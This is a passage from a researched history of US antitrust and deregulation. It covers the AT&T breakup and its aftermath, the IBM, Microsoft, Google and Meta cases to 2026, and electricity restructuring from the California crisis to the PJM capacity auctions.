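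Shared equipment went to the local companies if they used it more than AT&T did. AT&T had to keep supplying them with research and manufacturing until September 1987. The seven regional companies jointly owned a research and engineering organization, Bell Communications Research, with a first-year budget of $878 million and about 8,000 staff.

The old network favoured AT&T even when its rivals were connected, because the rivals' customers had to dial extra digits. The equal access rule required local companies to give every long-distance carrier connections of the same type, quality and price as AT&T's. They had to start by September 1984, cover a third of their lines by September 1985, and by September 1986 offer equal access at any exchange where a carrier asked for it. Customers could then choose a long-distance company once and dial normally. Old or small exchanges could get an exemption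 if conversion would cost far more than it was worth.

The decree also barred the regional companies from long distance, information services and manufacturing, since they still had local monopolies. Greene enforced these limits for more than a decade. In a 1987 opinion he considered motions to remove all of them, and the appeals court judge Silberman (1990) called one case the latest in "a stream of disputes".

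### Prices and market shares

Long-distance rates had fallen 30 percent by the beginning of 1987, according to the FCC's chairman, Mark Fowler. Part of the drop came from the FCC's decision to move some of the cost of local lines from long-distance charges to a fixed charge of $2 a month for each customer. The commission estimated that anyone who spent at least $4.65 a month on long-distance calls still saved money (Congressional Research Service 1987). Before a 30 percent cut, the same calls would have cost about $6.64, or $2 more. People who made few long-distance calls lost money. The Consumer Federation of America calculated that higher local rates had outweighed the savings for households as a whole.

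Local rates were already rising before the breakup. Average rates for unlimited local service rose only 70 percent in the three decades to 1970, but much faster after that. Telephone prices overall rose 4.3 percent a year from 1978 to 1988, compared with 6.1 percent for consumer prices in general. Later comparisons are harder because the carriers raised their basic rates from 1992 while offering many more discounts, and the price indexes missed much of the discounting, according to the FCC's *Trends in telephone service*.

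AT&T lost its share of the long-distance market slowly. It still had over 70 percent in 1990 (Shepherd and Graniere 1990), although more than 500 firms were already buying access to local networks in 1989, according to FCC statistics.

The equipment market changed faster. The Bell companies bought 92 percent of their equipment from Western Electric in 1982 and 58 percent in 1986. The number of American firms making telephone equipment rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987. But customers reported less satisfaction with their service in the years after the breakup.

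### Innovation after 1984

Many people feared that the breakup would ruin Bell Labs, where researchers had invented the transistor and the solar cell. Watzinger and Schnitzer tested the breakup's effect on invention as a whole. They compared 232 narrow fields of technology in which Bell had received at least five patents between 1965 and 1974 with 6,144 neighbouring fields in which it had received fewer. They asked whether the gap between the two groups changed.

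Patenting in Bell's fields and in the comparison group followed the same trend until 1982 and then diverged. From 1982 to 1990, American inventors filed 19 percent more patents a year in Bell's fields than the comparison predicts (uncertainty range 7 to 31 percent), or about 1,065 extra patents a year. Companies outside the Bell System accounted for the increase, and almost two-thirds of it came from firms that already held patents.

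To estimate the effect on Bell itself, the two economists built a stand-in from companies whose patenting had followed Bell's before 1982, weighted 49 percent IBM, 40 percent Kodak and 11 percent General Electric. Relative to this stand-in, patenting by Bell's successors fell by 24 percent of Bell's earlier average, but they filed more heavily cited patents. Four Nobel Prizes later went to work done at Bell Labs between 1982 and 1990.

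The result for the whole industry is fairly solid. Changes in patent law in the early 1980s may have encouraged companies to file more, but telecommunications research spending also rose, from about 4 to 6 percent of sales. Leaving out software and data patents lowers the estimate only to 16 percent. The timing is a bigger problem, because the gap opened in 1983, before the companies had separated. Inventors may have been preparing for a market they knew was coming, as the study assumes, or responding late to the equipment and long-distance rulings of the 1970s. The estimate for Bell is weaker, because IBM makes up half of the stand-in for Bell, and IBM's own antitrust case ended on the day Bell settled. If that freed IBM to invent more, the comparison exaggerates Bell's decline.

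The Bell breakup is also the only one of its kind in a century under the main American law against monopolies. The two economists found a similar rise in oil patents, of about 15 percent, after the government broke up Standard Oil in 1911. But in ProMarket's *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech, We Should Look Back to AT&T* (2023), they write that breakups can be enormously costly and make sense only where cheaper measures would not achieve the same benefits. Regulators had been trying cheaper measures at Bell for decades before the breakup.

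### The mergers

Congress replaced the decree with the Telecommunications Act of 1996. The act let the regional companies sell long-distance service once they had opened their local networks to competitors, and they began to merge. Bell Atlantic merged with its neighbour NYNEX and then with GTE, a large independent telephone company. It took the name Verizon in 2000 and later bought MCI. Southwestern Bell, by then called SBC, bought Pacific Telesis and Ameritech. In 2005 it bought AT&T itself for $16 billion and adopted its name, and in 2006 it bought BellSouth.

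| Part of the old Bell System | Owner in 1984 | Owner at the end of 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Local service | Seven regional companies | AT&T (the former SBC) in four regions, Verizon in two, Qwest in one |
| Long distance | AT&T | AT&T (the former SBC) |
| Equipment manufacturing | AT&T | Alcatel-Lucent |
| Bell Labs | AT&T | Mostly Alcatel-Lucent |

The equipment business never went back to the telephone companies. AT&T chose to spin it off in 1996 as Lucent Technologies, partly because rival carriers did not like buying from a competitor. Local and long-distance service came back under common ownership, but no single company controlled service across the whole country again. Customers kept the right to plug in any approved device, and rival carriers kept the right to connect. The new AT&T and Verizon competed with each other and with hundreds of smaller companies. When AT&T tried to buy the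 mobile carrier T-Mobile in 2011, the Justice Department moved to block the deal.

### Whether technology had already ended the monopoly

One view is that engineers had already undermined Bell's monopoly and the court only confirmed the result. Microwave towers let a tiny company build a long-distance route, and cheap electronics let outsiders make modems and answering machines. On this view, Bell was no longer a natural monopoly once small firms could do the work. The 1982 decree begins by citing "technological, economic and regulatory changes" since 1956 as its reason.

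Temin's history of MCI contradicts much of this. MCI had no technical advantage, because AT&T had been using microwave radio for years. MCI built more cheaply by using non-union crews and simpler structures, and it told the FCC that its rural stations did not need toilets. MCI's main opening was that the subsidies kept AT&T's prices above its costs. AT&T could not easily cut those prices, because the FCC would have objected. MCI also needed AT&T's local lines at both ends of every call, and only a regulator or a court could make AT&T share them. One more vote against MCI at the FCC in 1969 might have ended the business.

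The evidence also supports Temin. Free patents did not increase competition in telephone equipment after 1956, when outsiders had the technology but no access to customers. AT&T's share of long distance was still above 70 percent more than 20 years after the FCC approved MCI's first line. Shepherd and Graniere thought the share had fallen that far largely because regulators kept AT&T from matching its rivals' prices, and that the decline might slow or reverse if regulators stopped doing so.

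New technology did help to produce the settlement, though less directly. The Defense Department lobbied for AT&T in 1981 much as it had in the 1950s, but this time it failed, partly because Baxter and Greene would not give way. By then AT&T also wanted the 1956 ban lifted, which only the government could do. The ban had been a minor concession, but the rise of the computer industry had made it expensive for AT&T, so the government could offer to lift it in exchange for the local companies.

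## IBM, Microsoft and other breakups that did not happen, 1969 to 2026

On 8 January 1982, the day AT&T agreed to give up its local companies, William Baxter of the Justice Department dropped a suit to break up IBM after almost 13 years. Since then American officials have asked judges to split Microsoft, to make Google sell parts of its business and to make Meta sell Instagram and WhatsApp. They had won none of these breakups by December 2026. One judge ordered Microsoft to split in two, but an appeals court threw out the order before it took effect.

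### IBM, 1969 to 1982

In the 1960s IBM dominated the market for mainframes, the large computers that companies and government agencies used. Its cheapest model cost over $100,000, and it charged a single price for the machine, software and engineers' help. Seven much smaller manufacturers, known as the seven dwarfs, competed with it.

Attorney General Ramsey Clark sued IBM on 17 January 1969, the last business day of the Johnson administration. The government estimated that IBM took about 70 percent of annual revenue from general-purpose computers. According to the Department of Justice's *United States' Memorandum on the 1969 Case* (1995), the government's lawyers accused IBM of giving away software to protect its market share, selling "fighting machines" at unusually low profits to keep customers away from rivals, and announcing computers it was unlikely to deliver on time. They wanted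 the court to divide IBM into several companies.

According to *End of Action on I.B.M. Follows Erosion of its Dominant Position* (Feder, 1982), the government and IBM spent more than six years preparing for trial, though they did little in the first three. The trial ran from May 1975 to June 1981 before Judge David Edelstein, who sat without a jury and let the lawyers call almost any witness. One government witness testified for more than six months. The transcript reached 104,000 pages.

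The case also grew because the industry grew. By the start of the trial, more than half of the practices the government complained about involved products that had not existed in 1969, according to *The Ghosts of Antitrust Past* (Stapp, 2020). The government had also lost valuable evidence. Control Data, a supercomputer maker that had sued IBM in 1968, was helping the government and had compiled a database of IBM's alleged misconduct. In 1973 it settled and gave the database to IBM, which destroyed it.

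IBM's share of the revenue of the 100 largest American data-processing companies fell from 50 percent in 1968 to 37 percent in 1972 and 31 percent in 1979 (Levy and Welzer 1985, *System Error*). Customers were buying smaller computers from other firms, and new companies were selling equipment that worked with IBM's programs. But IBM largely kept its mainframe monopoly as the wider market grew. It still made 69 percent of mainframe sales in 1981, close to the share the government had complained of in 1969.

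The two sides began settlement talks in the summer of 1980 but broke them off in October. Jimmy Carter's antitrust chief, Sanford Litvack, was open to settling without a breakup, but Carter's election defeat cut Litvack's review of the case short. Litvack's successor, Baxter, reviewed the case for six months and declared it "without merit". He told reporters that one could argue IBM had a monopoly, but that it had won its market share legally and the evidence of unlawful conduct since then was "very, very weak". According to the Second Circuit's *In Re International Business Machines Corporation* (1982), Baxter also thought a victory would probably not survive an appeal, because Kodak had recently won a similar case. The opinion records that he also doubted the government could obtain a suitable remedy even if it proved that IBM had broken the law.

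That month, the antitrust lawyers Axinn and Stoll objected in *AT&T and IBM* that Baxter had dropped the case at an odd point, since both sides had finished presenting their evidence and a ruling from Edelstein would have cost little more. They feared that companies would conclude that the best defence was "delay and political good fortune". Edelstein also objected, after learning that Baxter had once consulted for IBM in a private antitrust suit. Justice Department investigators found nothing that disqualified Baxter, and the appeals court told Edelstein to stop pursuing the matter.

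Edelstein never ruled on the evidence, so nobody can be sure the government would have lost. IBM's lawyer said 16 federal judges had ruled for the company in other antitrust disputes, which suggests Baxter's view of the case was at least reasonable.

### Microsoft, 1998 to 2011

Microsoft's Windows ran on more than 90 percent of personal computers with Intel-compatible processors in the 1990s. Programmers wrote for Windows because it had the most users, and users bought it because it had the most programs. Netscape's web browser, released in 1994, threatened this advantage because programs that could run inside a browser would work on any computer, giving people less reason to buy Windows.

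Microsoft built its own browser, Internet Explorer, into Windows. It barred computer makers from removing the icon and persuaded internet providers and Apple to favour its browser over Netscape's. The Justice Department and 20 states sued in May 1998. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ruled against Microsoft, and on 7 June 2000 he ordered it to split into one company for Windows and another for its remaining products, including Office and Internet Explorer. It was the first major antitrust divestiture order since the Bell settlement, according to Crandall (2001), in *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases*. (The Sherman Act is the main American law against monopolies.)

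Seven judges of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled unanimously on 28 June 2001 that Microsoft had illegally maintained its monopoly. They overturned Jackson's finding that the company had tried to monopolize browsers, and ordered the lower court to reconsider the claim that it had illegally tied its browser to Windows.

The appeals court threw out the order to split Microsoft, partly because Judge Jackson had refused to hear evidence on the split and had barely explained it. He had also given secret interviews to reporters during the trial, so the court took him off the case. It left open the possibility of a breakup but wanted clearer proof that Microsoft owed its monopoly to the illegal conduct. It also pointed out that courts had mostly broken up companies formed by mergers, whereas Microsoft had grown as a single company.

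The government never tried to supply that proof. In September 2001 the Justice Department, now under George W. Bush, announced that it would no longer seek a breakup, and it settled with Microsoft in November. Microsoft agreed to let computer makers install and promote rival software, not to retaliate against those that did, and to publish technical details that rivals' software needed to work with Windows. Nine states rejected the settlement and sought stricter terms, but a new judge approved most of it in 2002. It expired in 2011.

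### Google and Meta, 2020 to December 2026

The Justice Department sued Google over its search engine in October 2020. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, largely by paying Apple, phone makers and others to make it the default search engine. The payments totaled more than $26 billion in 2021. The government wanted Google to sell Chrome, its web browser, which sends many users to its search engine.

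Judge Amit Mehta refused in September 2025 to make Google sell Chrome. He thought the government had overreached, since Google had not used its ownership of Chrome to carry out the illegal conduct. He also wrote that generative AI had changed the case, because investors were now putting huge sums into chatbots that might compete with search. He banned exclusive distribution contracts for Google's search engine, Chrome, its voice assistant and its Gemini AI app. Google may still pay to be the default, but he later limited those agreements to one year. Google must share some of its search data with qualified competitors, which can include AI companies.

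The government and Google both appealed. The government wants the court to stop Google from sharing its advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states argue that otherwise Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google wants the whole verdict overturned. Both asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

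A second case concerns Google's software for placing advertisements on websites. Publishers manage their advertising space with a Google program, DFP, and a Google exchange, AdX, auctions it to advertisers. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally tied the two together. The Justice Department and 17 states wanted Google to sell both (Montoya, 2026, *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*). On 2 September 2026 Brinkema ordered Google to change how the system works but refused to order a sale, which she called "neither realistic nor needed" (TechSpot, *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*). The Justice Department praised the order and kept open the option to appeal.

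The European Commission, which looked at the same conduct, fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 and took the opposite view, saying that only the sale of part of the business would solve the problem (Constantin 2026, *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*). It had not forced a sale either. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, argues that both American judges found serious offences and then left Google with the means to repeat them. Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government in both cases.

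The government did worse against Meta. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued in December 2020 to undo Facebook's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in November 2025, holding that the FTC had to prove a current monopoly and finding that TikTok and YouTube now competed with Meta's apps. The FTC has appealed. Meta told the appeals court that friends' posts make up less than 15 percent of Facebook's news feed and 5 percent of Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). If so, the FTC defined its market around a use, keeping up with friends, that now accounts for a small part of what Meta sells to advertisers.

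### Why only the Bell case succeeded

| Case | Filed | What the government wanted to separate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell System | 1974 | Local companies and Western Electric | AT&T agreed in 1982 to give up the local companies |
| IBM | 1969 | IBM into several companies | Government dropped the case in 1982 |
| Microsoft | 1998 | Windows from other products | Judge ordered it in 2000, appeals court reversed in 2001 |
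| Google search | 2020 | Chrome | Judge refused in 2025, appeals pending |
| Meta | 2020 | Instagram and WhatsApp | Meta won in 2025, appeal pending |
| Google advertising | 2023 | AdX and DFP | Judge refused in 2026 |

A change of administration can end a suit, but it does not explain the Google or Meta rulings. New Republican administrations gave up both the IBM and the Microsoft breakups. However, Baxter pursued Bell under the same administration that dropped the IBM case, against the wishes of much of it. The Google search case began under Donald Trump and continued under Joe Biden and then Trump again, and the government was still asking for a sale when the judge refused.

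Bell was also easier to divide in one respect, because it was partly regulated and Baxter wanted to separate its regulated local service from its other businesses. IBM had no such boundary, though it could probably have been divided somehow. According to the law professor Tim Wu's *Tech Dominance and the Policeman at the Elbow*, IBM's chief executive, Frank Cary, put its smaller businesses in a separate division in the 1970s partly because he thought a breakup might come. Instagram and WhatsApp had once been independent companies, and Google's ad exchange is a distinct product. Separable parts may help the government's case, but they were not enough to win a breakup in any of these cases.

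How closely the remedy fitted the offence made more difference. Bell used its local lines to shut out rivals, so separating them from long distance removed both the means and the motive. Splitting IBM would not obviously have stopped its successors from announcing computers too early. The appeals court found the link too weak in Microsoft's case, and so did Mehta in Google's search case. The advertising case is the exception, because the government had proved that Google illegally tied two products together and wanted it to sell both, but Brinkema still preferred rules about conduct.

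Slow courts hurt the government in several of these cases. Scherer (2018), in *Technological Innovation and Monopolization*, reviewed seven major cases and concluded that judges can weigh innovation but usually take far too long. Smaller computers had become important by the time IBM's trial ended. Mehta and Boasberg both relied on competition that had grown since the government sued. Bell's case took seven years, but hardly any customers gained a choice of local telephone company in that time.

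AT&T was the only defendant that agreed to a breakup, because it expected to lose and wanted to enter the computer business. IBM expected to win, and the government had nothing comparable to offer it. Microsoft settled only after the government had stopped seeking a breakup.

If a company does not consent to a breakup, the government has to persuade a trial judge to order one and an appeals court to uphold it. Crandall looked at more than a century of cases against single firms that had not grown by merger or conspiracy, and found that only four or five had led to structural remedies. Bell consented to its breakup, so it is a poor guide to what a court will impose on an unwilling company. Crandall doubts that even the Bell breakup was necessary, because he thinks a simple rule could have produced the same competition. But regulators had tried rules on Bell for years before 1982, with limited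 success.

### IBM's software and the personal computer

Wu argues that the IBM suit succeeded without a verdict. He says a company that expects to defend its conduct in court behaves more carefully, as people do with "a policeman at the elbow". His best evidence is IBM's decision to charge for software separately, known as unbundling.

IBM's general counsel, Burke Marshall, believed that selling software and hardware for one price clearly violated antitrust law and that IBM would lose if it had to defend the practice. Thomas Watson Jr., the chief executive, announced a task force in December 1968, a month before the government sued. On 23 June 1969 IBM offered 17 programs for separate lease but kept operating systems free. It also cut hardware prices by 3 percent, which customers thought was far too little.

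Two members of the task force described the motive in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Hugh Williams and Burton Grad* (1985). Williams said the aim was "primarily to avoid a Justice Department suit", although Control Data's suit also mattered, and that IBM would have waited another five years if it could. They were speaking 16 years later, but Watson gave a similar account in his memoirs. Franklin Fisher, who had been a witness for IBM, and other economists argued in 1983 that the company mainly wanted to cut its support costs. The insiders' accounts are stronger evidence and fit the timing.

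Stapp thinks unbundling would have happened anyway, since computer companies have repeatedly combined and separated their products. A few firms were already selling software, and IBM's standard System/360 mainframes gave them a large market. Wu accepts that nobody can know, and claims only that the antitrust case sped up unbundling. Wu's claim seems right, but unbundling was slow to have much effect. American sales of packaged software were still only $5.9 billion in 1987.

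The argument that antitrust pressure influenced IBM is weaker for the personal computer. IBM built its first PC, released in 1981, mostly from other companies' parts and licensed its operating system from Microsoft without demanding exclusive rights. Other manufacturers could then buy the same system and sell compatible machines. Bill Lowe, who led the project, said that they bought parts to save time, but that does not explain the licence, because an exclusive one would have been just as quick. Some historians think IBM left the licence non-exclusive because it feared antitrust trouble. Bill Gates said in 1994 that Microsoft had offered IBM a low fixed fee in return for the right to sell to everyone else.

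In 1986 IBM also turned down a chance to buy 10 percent of Microsoft because, by Lowe's account, it did not want to seem too dominant in PCs. The government had dropped its case four years earlier, but IBM remained under a 1956 consent decree, so its lawyers still had reason to be careful. IBM's pricing suggests less caution. Levy and Welzer found that it charged about 20 percent less than other mainframe makers for comparable computers from 1981 to 1983, and that its share of the wider industry rose to about 36 percent.

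Levy and Welzer think the suit had made computers more expensive. A company that expects a court to take away its future customers has less reason to keep prices low to retain them. It can take larger profits now, and losing some market share also helps its defence. They cite studies showing that IBM charged 30 to 40 percent more than its rivals in 1967. But the Justice Department only began investigating that year, and estimates for 1971 were between 10 and 35 percent, so the figures do not show a rise after the suit. The later discount could equally be a response to the companies making compatible mainframes.

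### Microsoft and the young internet companies

Some people make the same argument about Microsoft, saying that fear of another lawsuit stopped it from using Windows and Internet Explorer to crush Google in the early 2000s. Microsoft had the means, because about nine in ten web users used its browser after Netscape collapsed.

The settlement clearly protected Google in one case. Google complained that Windows Vista, released to consumers in 2007, made it hard to use a rival program for searching the files on a computer, and Microsoft agreed that year to let users choose a different default. Google had also complained in 2006 that a new version of Internet Explorer favoured Microsoft's search engine, but the Justice Department decided that users could change the setting easily enough and took no action.

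The simpler explanation for most of Google's early growth is that its search engine was better. Microsoft had no search engine of its own until the mid-2000s. Robert Crandall and Charles Jackson studied the IBM, AT&T and Microsoft cases and concluded that new technology, "apparently not unleashed by the antitrust litigation", had caused the main changes in all three markets, as quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *Did Antitrust Really Make a Difference in Major High Tech Cases* (2011). Wu replies that their account leaves out IBM's unbundling of its software.

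Microsoft was still willing to attempt a very large purchase while under the court's supervision. It offered $44.6 billion for Yahoo in 2008 and gave up when Yahoo held out for more. Gates said in 2019 that the lawsuit had distracted him and that without it people would be using Windows on their phones instead of Google's Android. He was best placed to see how the case affected Microsoft's managers, but he also had an interest in blaming it for his company's failure in phones.

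## Electricity deregulation and its partial retreat, 1978 to 2026

In the late 1990s, state legislatures split up many electricity monopolies by statute, which American courts never did to IBM, Microsoft or Google. They separated power generation from delivery, and some made utilities sell their power plants. Most people call this deregulation, but "restructuring" is more accurate because government agencies still regulate much of the industry. The laws reconfigured the system without dismantling it, since the same wires still carried power to the same customers. Several states have since reversed part of the restructuring.

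### How the bargain came apart

The bargain Insull had sought in Illinois gave a utility a monopoly in its area in exchange for state control of its prices. Regulators set those prices by cost of service, which lets a company charge enough to cover its reasonable operating costs and earn a set return on its investment. If a utility builds a $1 billion power plant and the allowed return is 10 percent, customers pay $100 million for that return in the first year, on top of fuel, wages and the gradual repayment of the plant's cost. The arrangement made sense as long as generation was a natural monopoly.

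The bargain was already under strain by the mid-1970s. Steady gains in generating efficiency had ended, which Hirsh calls technological stasis, so utilities could not offset the fuel shock of 1973. Overruns on nuclear plants added to the costs they had to recover.

Congress then weakened the case for monopoly almost by accident. To save energy, the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 encouraged companies other than utilities to generate power from renewable sources or by cogeneration, which produces electricity and useful heat from the same fuel, and it required utilities to buy that power. Because the newcomers often matched the utilities' costs, generation no longer looked like a natural monopoly, although the wires still did. *Electricity Restructuring*, an analysis on the Justice Department's website, gives the same reason for opening only part of the industry to competition,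 explaining that an efficient power plant had become small enough for several owners to compete.

The new producers needed the utilities' transmission lines to reach other buyers, much as MCI had needed AT&T's local lines. According to Wolfram, the Energy Policy Act of 1992 opened the lines to them and let states go further. Many utilities resisted sharing their lines. In 1996 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale electricity markets, ordered utilities to give all producers access without discrimination.

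### Why some states restructured

Every state could buy the same generating equipment, so technology alone cannot explain why only some states restructured. Borenstein and Bushnell (2015) argue in *The U.S. Electricity Industry After 20 Years of Restructuring* that the main political motive for restructuring was to shift costs onto someone else.

In the 1990s many utilities had more power plants than they needed, and natural gas was cheap. The market price of power depends on the cost of producing one more unit, so it was low. Regulated rates were higher because they also covered the cost of plants already built. Suppose a utility charges $60 per megawatt-hour for generation and the market price is $25. (A megawatt-hour is a little more than an average American home uses in a month.) A factory that can buy on the market saves $35 per megawatt-hour, but that $35 was paying for the old plants.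 The plant costs that the utility can no longer recover at the market price are called stranded costs. Its shareholders or other customers have to cover them, so most of the factory's saving is a loss to those groups.

Investors saw the danger, and shares in the largest utilities in California, Pennsylvania and New England fell sharply. The utilities argued that regulators had approved nearly all of the old plants and had required some of them. The restructuring states agreed and promised to repay all or nearly all of the stranded costs, usually by freezing retail rates above the market price for several years. The customers who had pushed for restructuring to avoid paying for the old plants still paid for most of them.

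Prices before the change support this explanation. In 1997 electricity cost an average of 8.8 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh) in the states that later relied most on independent producers and 5.7 cents in the others. The Southeast, which had cheap power and politically strong utilities, changed little. By October 2000, 23 states and Washington, DC, had passed laws that let customers choose a supplier, and all but five states had begun some kind of restructuring.

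### The California crisis

In 1996, California became the first large state to pass a restructuring law, and no legislator voted against it. The market opened on 31 March 1998. More than 200 companies registered to sell electricity, and the average wholesale price on the first day was just under $20 per MWh, compared with about $24 before. Households had already received a 10 percent rate cut. The system seemed to work for two years.

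Wholesale prices began to climb in May 2000 and passed $500 per MWh. San Diego's utility had already paid off its stranded costs, which ended its rate freeze, so its customers' bills rose immediately and they protested. Customers of the two larger utilities, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) and Southern California Edison, still paid about 10 cents per kWh, of which only about 6 cents covered generation. When a utility bought power at 30 cents per kWh, it lost 24 cents on each kWh, or $120 a month on a home that used 500 kWh.

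The average wholesale price peaked at more than $300 per MWh in February 2001. In the first half of that year the grid operator declared 38 emergencies at the most serious level, after one in all of 2000, and rationed power with rolling blackouts of 60 to 90 minutes. PG&E declared bankruptcy in April, and Southern California Edison came close.

Four rules did most to turn a shortage into a financial collapse.

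| Rule | Purpose | Effect in 2000 and 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities sold many of their power plants | To create competitors | Utilities had to buy power they had once generated themselves |
| Utilities could not sign long-term contracts at fixed prices | To let them benefit as prices fell | They paid the current price, however high, for power they could not do without |
| Retail rates stayed frozen until utilities recovered stranded costs, or until March 2002 | To pay for old plants and protect households | Utilities lost money on every sale, and customers had no reason to use less |
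| The grid operator capped wholesale prices from 2000 | To limit the increases | Generators sold power in other states, where they could charge more |

California was also unlucky. The price its industrial customers paid for natural gas rose 4.5 times between September 1999 and April 2001. The state imported about a fifth of its electricity, much of it from dams in Oregon and Washington, where low rainfall had reduced output.

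Some sellers made the shortage worse. Generating companies took plants out of service as prices rose, saying they needed maintenance or had reached their annual pollution limits. Recorded conversations, especially among traders at Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in late 2001, suggest that some firms held back power to push up prices. Borenstein and Bushnell report that academic researchers and regulators both found too little competition among sellers. But the rules exposed the utilities to this conduct. If the utilities had bought most of their power a year ahead, a trader who raised the price for one afternoon would have gained much less. FERC also blamed a "fatally flawed market design" in 2003.

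In January 2001 Governor Gray Davis declared an emergency and authorised the state's water department to buy power, because generators no longer trusted the utilities to pay. The department signed long-term contracts, and regulators raised retail rates. Rebates for efficient appliances and new conservation programmes helped cut June peak demand to 14 percent below the previous year's. By early 2002 the wholesale price was between $30 and $35 per MWh. It is hard to say how much each change contributed, because the state made them within months of each other. The state still had $43 billion of contracts at about $70 per MWh, twice the new market price. Regulators had ended customers' right to choose a supplier in September 2001.

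### Pennsylvania and the retreat

Policymakers in seven other states put their restructuring plans on hold after the California crisis. Pennsylvania, however, had avoided the same trouble under a law passed only a few months after California's. The state let its utilities keep their power plants and sign long-term contracts. It also opened its market in 1999 with surplus power and belonged to PJM, an established grid operator serving several mid-Atlantic states. In March 2001 Governor Tom Ridge announced that more than a million Pennsylvanians had shopped for power and that customers had saved $3 billion. The state's rates had fallen from 15 percent above the national average to below it.

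Pennsylvania's experience shows that California's rules were not the only way to restructure, but comparing the two states cannot show which difference mattered most. Pennsylvania's spare capacity might have protected it even under bad rules. Its household market also faded, with competing suppliers' share of sales falling from 11 percent in 2001 to 2 percent in 2009. The utilities still controlled 82 percent of the state's generation, which gave them strong influence over prices, and soon few rivals could undercut them. About 44 percent of the customers who had switched went back, and 26 of the 96 new suppliers left. In Texas, competing suppliers had about 60 percent of household sales from 2002 to 2009, partly because state law assigned a supplier to any household that did not choose one.

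Other states had postponed the problem by freezing rates. When the freeze in Illinois ended in January 2007, rates rose 26 percent for one utility's customers and 55 percent for another's. Maryland and Massachusetts had similar increases. Virginia restored a form of regulation in 2007 and ended its experiment with retail competition. By January 2010 eight states had suspended their restructuring.

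During the same years, the federal government gained authority over the grid. On 14 August 2003 a sagging line in Ohio touched a tree and started a blackout that affected more than 50 million people. Some observers partly blamed restructuring, because it had given utilities little reason to invest in lines that would carry their competitors' power, but the official investigators did not examine that question. Congress then made reliability standards compulsory and gave FERC authority, previously held by the states, over some new transmission routes.

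### Prices and efficiency

Borenstein and Bushnell compared the average retail price per kWh in states where independent producers generated at least 40 percent of the power in 2012 with the average price in all other states.

| States | 1997 | 2007 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restructured | 8.83 | 11.99 | 11.95 |
| Other | 5.67 | 7.23 | 8.57 |
| Difference | 3.16 | 4.76 | 3.38 |

Studies with data ending around 2007 found that prices had risen faster in restructured states than in other states, and the *New York Times* published a series of articles on that result. Five years later, the price difference between the two groups had almost returned to its 1997 level.

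The two economists attribute the swing mostly to natural gas. In a wholesale market, the last plant needed to meet demand sets the price for everyone, and that plant usually burns gas. If gas plants supply a fifth of a state's power and their costs rise by $40 per MWh, average cost and rates rise by $8 under regulation. In a market, the price of all the power can rise by $40, and the owners of coal and nuclear plants keep the difference. Gas prices nearly tripled in the first half of the 2000s, so plants that utilities had treated as a burden in 1998 were very profitable by 2007. Gas prices fell sharply after 2008.

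A statistical test on state prices from 1998 to 2012 supports the same conclusion. Gas prices affected retail rates nearly twice as strongly in states with only independent generation as in states with none, and restructuring had no detectable effect of its own. But a 10 percent rise in gas prices was associated with only about a 0.5 percent rise in electricity rates in the same year, so the test does not show that gas explains the whole swing. Rate freezes may have delayed some of the effect.

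The evidence of greater efficiency is stronger. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that nuclear plants sold to independent owners increased their output by 10 percent between 1998 and 2010 relative to plants that stayed under regulation, a gain worth about $2.5 billion a year. Independent companies owned no American nuclear generation in 1997 and almost half of it by 2012. Regulated plants in restructuring states also made modest savings, mainly on labour. Borenstein and Bushnell count the regional grid operators as the clearest success, because these operators let utilities that had run their own small networks trade power worth billions of dollars.

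Competition for households produced few new services. Every supplier sold identical electricity over the same wires, and most meters recorded only total use, so suppliers could not offer most households cheaper power at times of day when demand was low.

### Data centers and capacity prices

Rising demand revived the argument over who should own power plants. PJM now serves 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC. It holds auctions in advance to buy capacity, which is a plant owner's promise that the plant will be available when needed. At $325 per megawatt per day, the owner of a 500-megawatt plant receives about $59 million a year before selling any power.

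PJM's peak demand forecast for 2027–28 was about 5,250 megawatts higher than its forecast for 2026–27, and data centers accounted for nearly 5,100 megawatts of the increase (PJM 2025). Capacity prices had already reached a record in 2024. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania complained, and in April 2025 FERC approved a price cap and floor that he had negotiated with PJM (S&P Global 2025). The next three auctions all reached the cap, at $329.17, $333.44 and $325 per megawatt-day (OPIS, *PJM's 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Clears at Price Cap for Third Time*).

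The last of these auctions, held in July 2026, committed buyers to $16.4 billion for 2028–29 and still left the region's reserves 6,831 megawatts below its reliability standard (PJM, 2026). The shortfall does not make blackouts certain. Data centers account for about $6.3 billion of the cost (Industrial Info Resources, *Data Centers Create About US$6.3 Billion in Electric Costs for PJM Customers*), or 38 percent.

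High prices, which are meant to attract new plants, have so far attracted few. New and upgraded plants won contracts for 2,668 megawatts in the first of the three capped auctions, 774 in the second and 525 in the third, according to POWER Magazine. The 525 megawatts were 0.4 percent of the capacity PJM bought in that auction, so nearly all the money went to existing plants. Developers also face long waits to connect to PJM's grid, and the price cap gives them less reason to build. The auctions are therefore a poor test of whether competition can supply enough power, but customers still have to pay the resulting prices.

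### Utilities ask for their power plants back

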